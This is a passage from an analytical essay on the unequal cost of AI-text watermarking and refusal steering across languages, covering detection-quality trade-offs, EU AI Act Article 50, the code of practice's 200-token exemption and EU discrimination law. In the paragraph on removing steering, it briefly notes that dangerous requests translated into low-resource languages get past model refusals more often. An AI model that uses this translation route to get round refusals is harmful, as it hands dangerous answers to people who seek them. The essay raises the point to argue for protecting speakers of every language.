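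The standards also differ in whether they count languages or people. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2022), by Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, weights performance in each language by demand. The weights can range from counting every speaker equally to counting every language equally. Suppose 1,500 million people use the invented model in English, 600 million in Hindi and 50 million in Yoruba. With the same setting in every language, the average loss is 4.3 points per language but only 2.9 per person. Removing the whole Yoruba loss would lower the per-language average by 2 points and the per-person average by 0.14. A provider that looks only at average user satisfaction will therefore see little reason to help the smallest group, even when that group loses most.

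For a watermark, the most defensible rule is probably to compare languages by both quality and protection, give extra weight to the worst-off languages, and reject any change that makes one language worse without helping anyone. Languages need not score equally under this rule, but a provider must explain why one loses more quality than others and what its speakers get in exchange.

### More loss and less protection

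When every language uses the same setting, Yoruba in the example loses three times as much quality as English and also gets weaker detection. This case is easier to judge than the others because there is no better protection to justify the greater loss. Yoruba speakers may still gain overall if they value 75% detection more than 6 points of quality, but they would be worse off than English speakers in both respects.

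To find such cases, researchers have to look at detection and quality together for the same language. Nemecek and colleagues plot one against the other for each watermark, with a point for each language on each model, and calculate the average distance between the points. For base models, the distance was 0.066 for DIP and 0.070 for EXPEdit, although DIP preserved text well in almost all cases and EXPEdit in almost none. They therefore warn against interpreting the distance without the plot.

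The number is also the same for a trade-off and a double disadvantage. Suppose one language scores 0.9 for detection and 0.5 for quality, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9. The distance between them is 0.57. It is also 0.57 if the first language scores 0.9 on both measures and the second scores 0.5 on both, which is far more unfair. It would be more useful to count the languages that score lower than another language on both measures.

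The audit has at least one clear trade-off. With XSIR on the base version of Qwen, Hindi had the lowest MAUVE score of the eleven languages but a far higher detection rate than English. Even this advantage is uncertain, because the 1% false-alarm rate was an average over all languages. If every false alarm had been in Hindi, the detector would have wrongly flagged 11% of unwatermarked Hindi texts. *Who Gets Flagged?* recommends reporting missed texts and false alarms separately for each group, because missed texts harm readers and false alarms harm writers.

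A provider could avoid the quality cost in a language by not applying the intervention there. Omitting a watermark would restore the quality but leave readers of that language with no way to trace machine text. It might also attract people who want to avoid detection. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the monitoring organisation NewsGuard has found more than 3,000 AI-generated news sites in 16 languages, so readers of languages other than English need protection too.

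The case against removing steering is stronger. Without it, three models in an earlier experiment refused harmful requests only about half as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Leaving low-resource languages unsteered to avoid wrongful refusals would keep that gap. It would also put other people at risk, since anyone can translate a dangerous request into Swahili and translate the answer back. Removing an intervention makes sense if it hardly works in a language and still does damage there. Otherwise, a provider should first look for a better version.

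### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way and to make it detectable. The marking has to work reliably, withstand common changes to the text and fit with other providers' systems, but only as far as current technology permits, and with allowance for cost and the type of content. The article has no provision on performance by language and no exception for languages in which marking works badly, so a provider probably could not leave Maltese text unmarked to preserve its quality.

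The duty has covered older systems as well as new ones since the grace period ended on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty also affects private users. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) gives the example of a deepfake on a personal Christmas card, which the provider of the AI system must mark even though the sender has no duty to label it.

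The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the voluntary code of practice as adequate. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply, while others must show that their own methods are adequate. The code requires signatories to test how detection accuracy varies with the "length, size, diversity, and semantics" of the content. "Diversity" could include languages, but the code doesn't specify this. It refers to language only in other contexts, such as the wording of visible labels, spoken disclaimers, and whether a watermark survives translation into another language and back.

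The code also does not limit how much quality a text may lose. The first draft called for marking that worked "without hampering the quality of the generated content", according to a summary in BCLP's *AI Office Publishes Its First Code of Practice on AI-Generated Content Transparency* (2026). The final rules for providers have no such clause. They require watermarks to be imperceptible, which rules out obvious damage. But if a watermark causes a wrong word ending in Hindi, a reader may blame the model, and the watermark would still be imperceptible in the code's sense.

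One rule in the code will probably affect languages unequally. Signatories don't have to watermark texts shorter than 200 tokens, which Bontcheva equates with roughly 150 words. That is about right for English. A note of 100 English words takes about 133 tokens and is exempt, but in a language that needs twice as many tokens, the same note takes about 267 and needs a watermark. Detection at the threshold may also be less reliable in that language. With a green-list bias of 2, the 30-token sentences from the earlier calculations would give a detector an average z-score of 10.8 over 200 tokens, while the 60-token sentences would give 5.8. A threshold based on the length of an equivalent English text would be fairer. The threshold could be changed when the European Commission reviews the code, which it plans to do at least every two years.

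*Who Gets Flagged?* appeared two months before the final code and found that neither the AI Act nor China's labelling rules required detection to be tested separately for each language. It proposed adding such tests to the Act's assessments for high-risk systems. Those requirements don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and most text generators are not high-risk systems. The proposal also covers only detection, so a watermark could pass every test and still reduce the quality of Hindi text more than English text.

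General discrimination law is broader. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on any ground, including language. The code refers to the Charter in its objectives but not to this article. Under Article 51, the Charter binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. A claim against the Commission or a national regulator for approving unequal marking would therefore fit the Charter more easily than a claim against a company. In *Egenberger* (2018), however, the EU's Court of Justice allowed a job applicant to rely on Article 21 against a private employer. That case concerned religion, and no court appears to have extended it to the quality of AI text in different languages.

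The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 does bind companies that sell goods and services. It covers ethnic origin, not language, but a rule that harms speakers of one language will often harm one ethnic group more than others. The directive allows a neutral rule that does this if the rule has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Preventing deception is clearly a legitimate aim, so the dispute would be about necessity, that is, whether the provider could have used a watermark that did less damage in the claimant's language. To win, the claimant would need to show that the watermark reduced quality in that language, but neither Article 50 nor the code requires providers to measure this.
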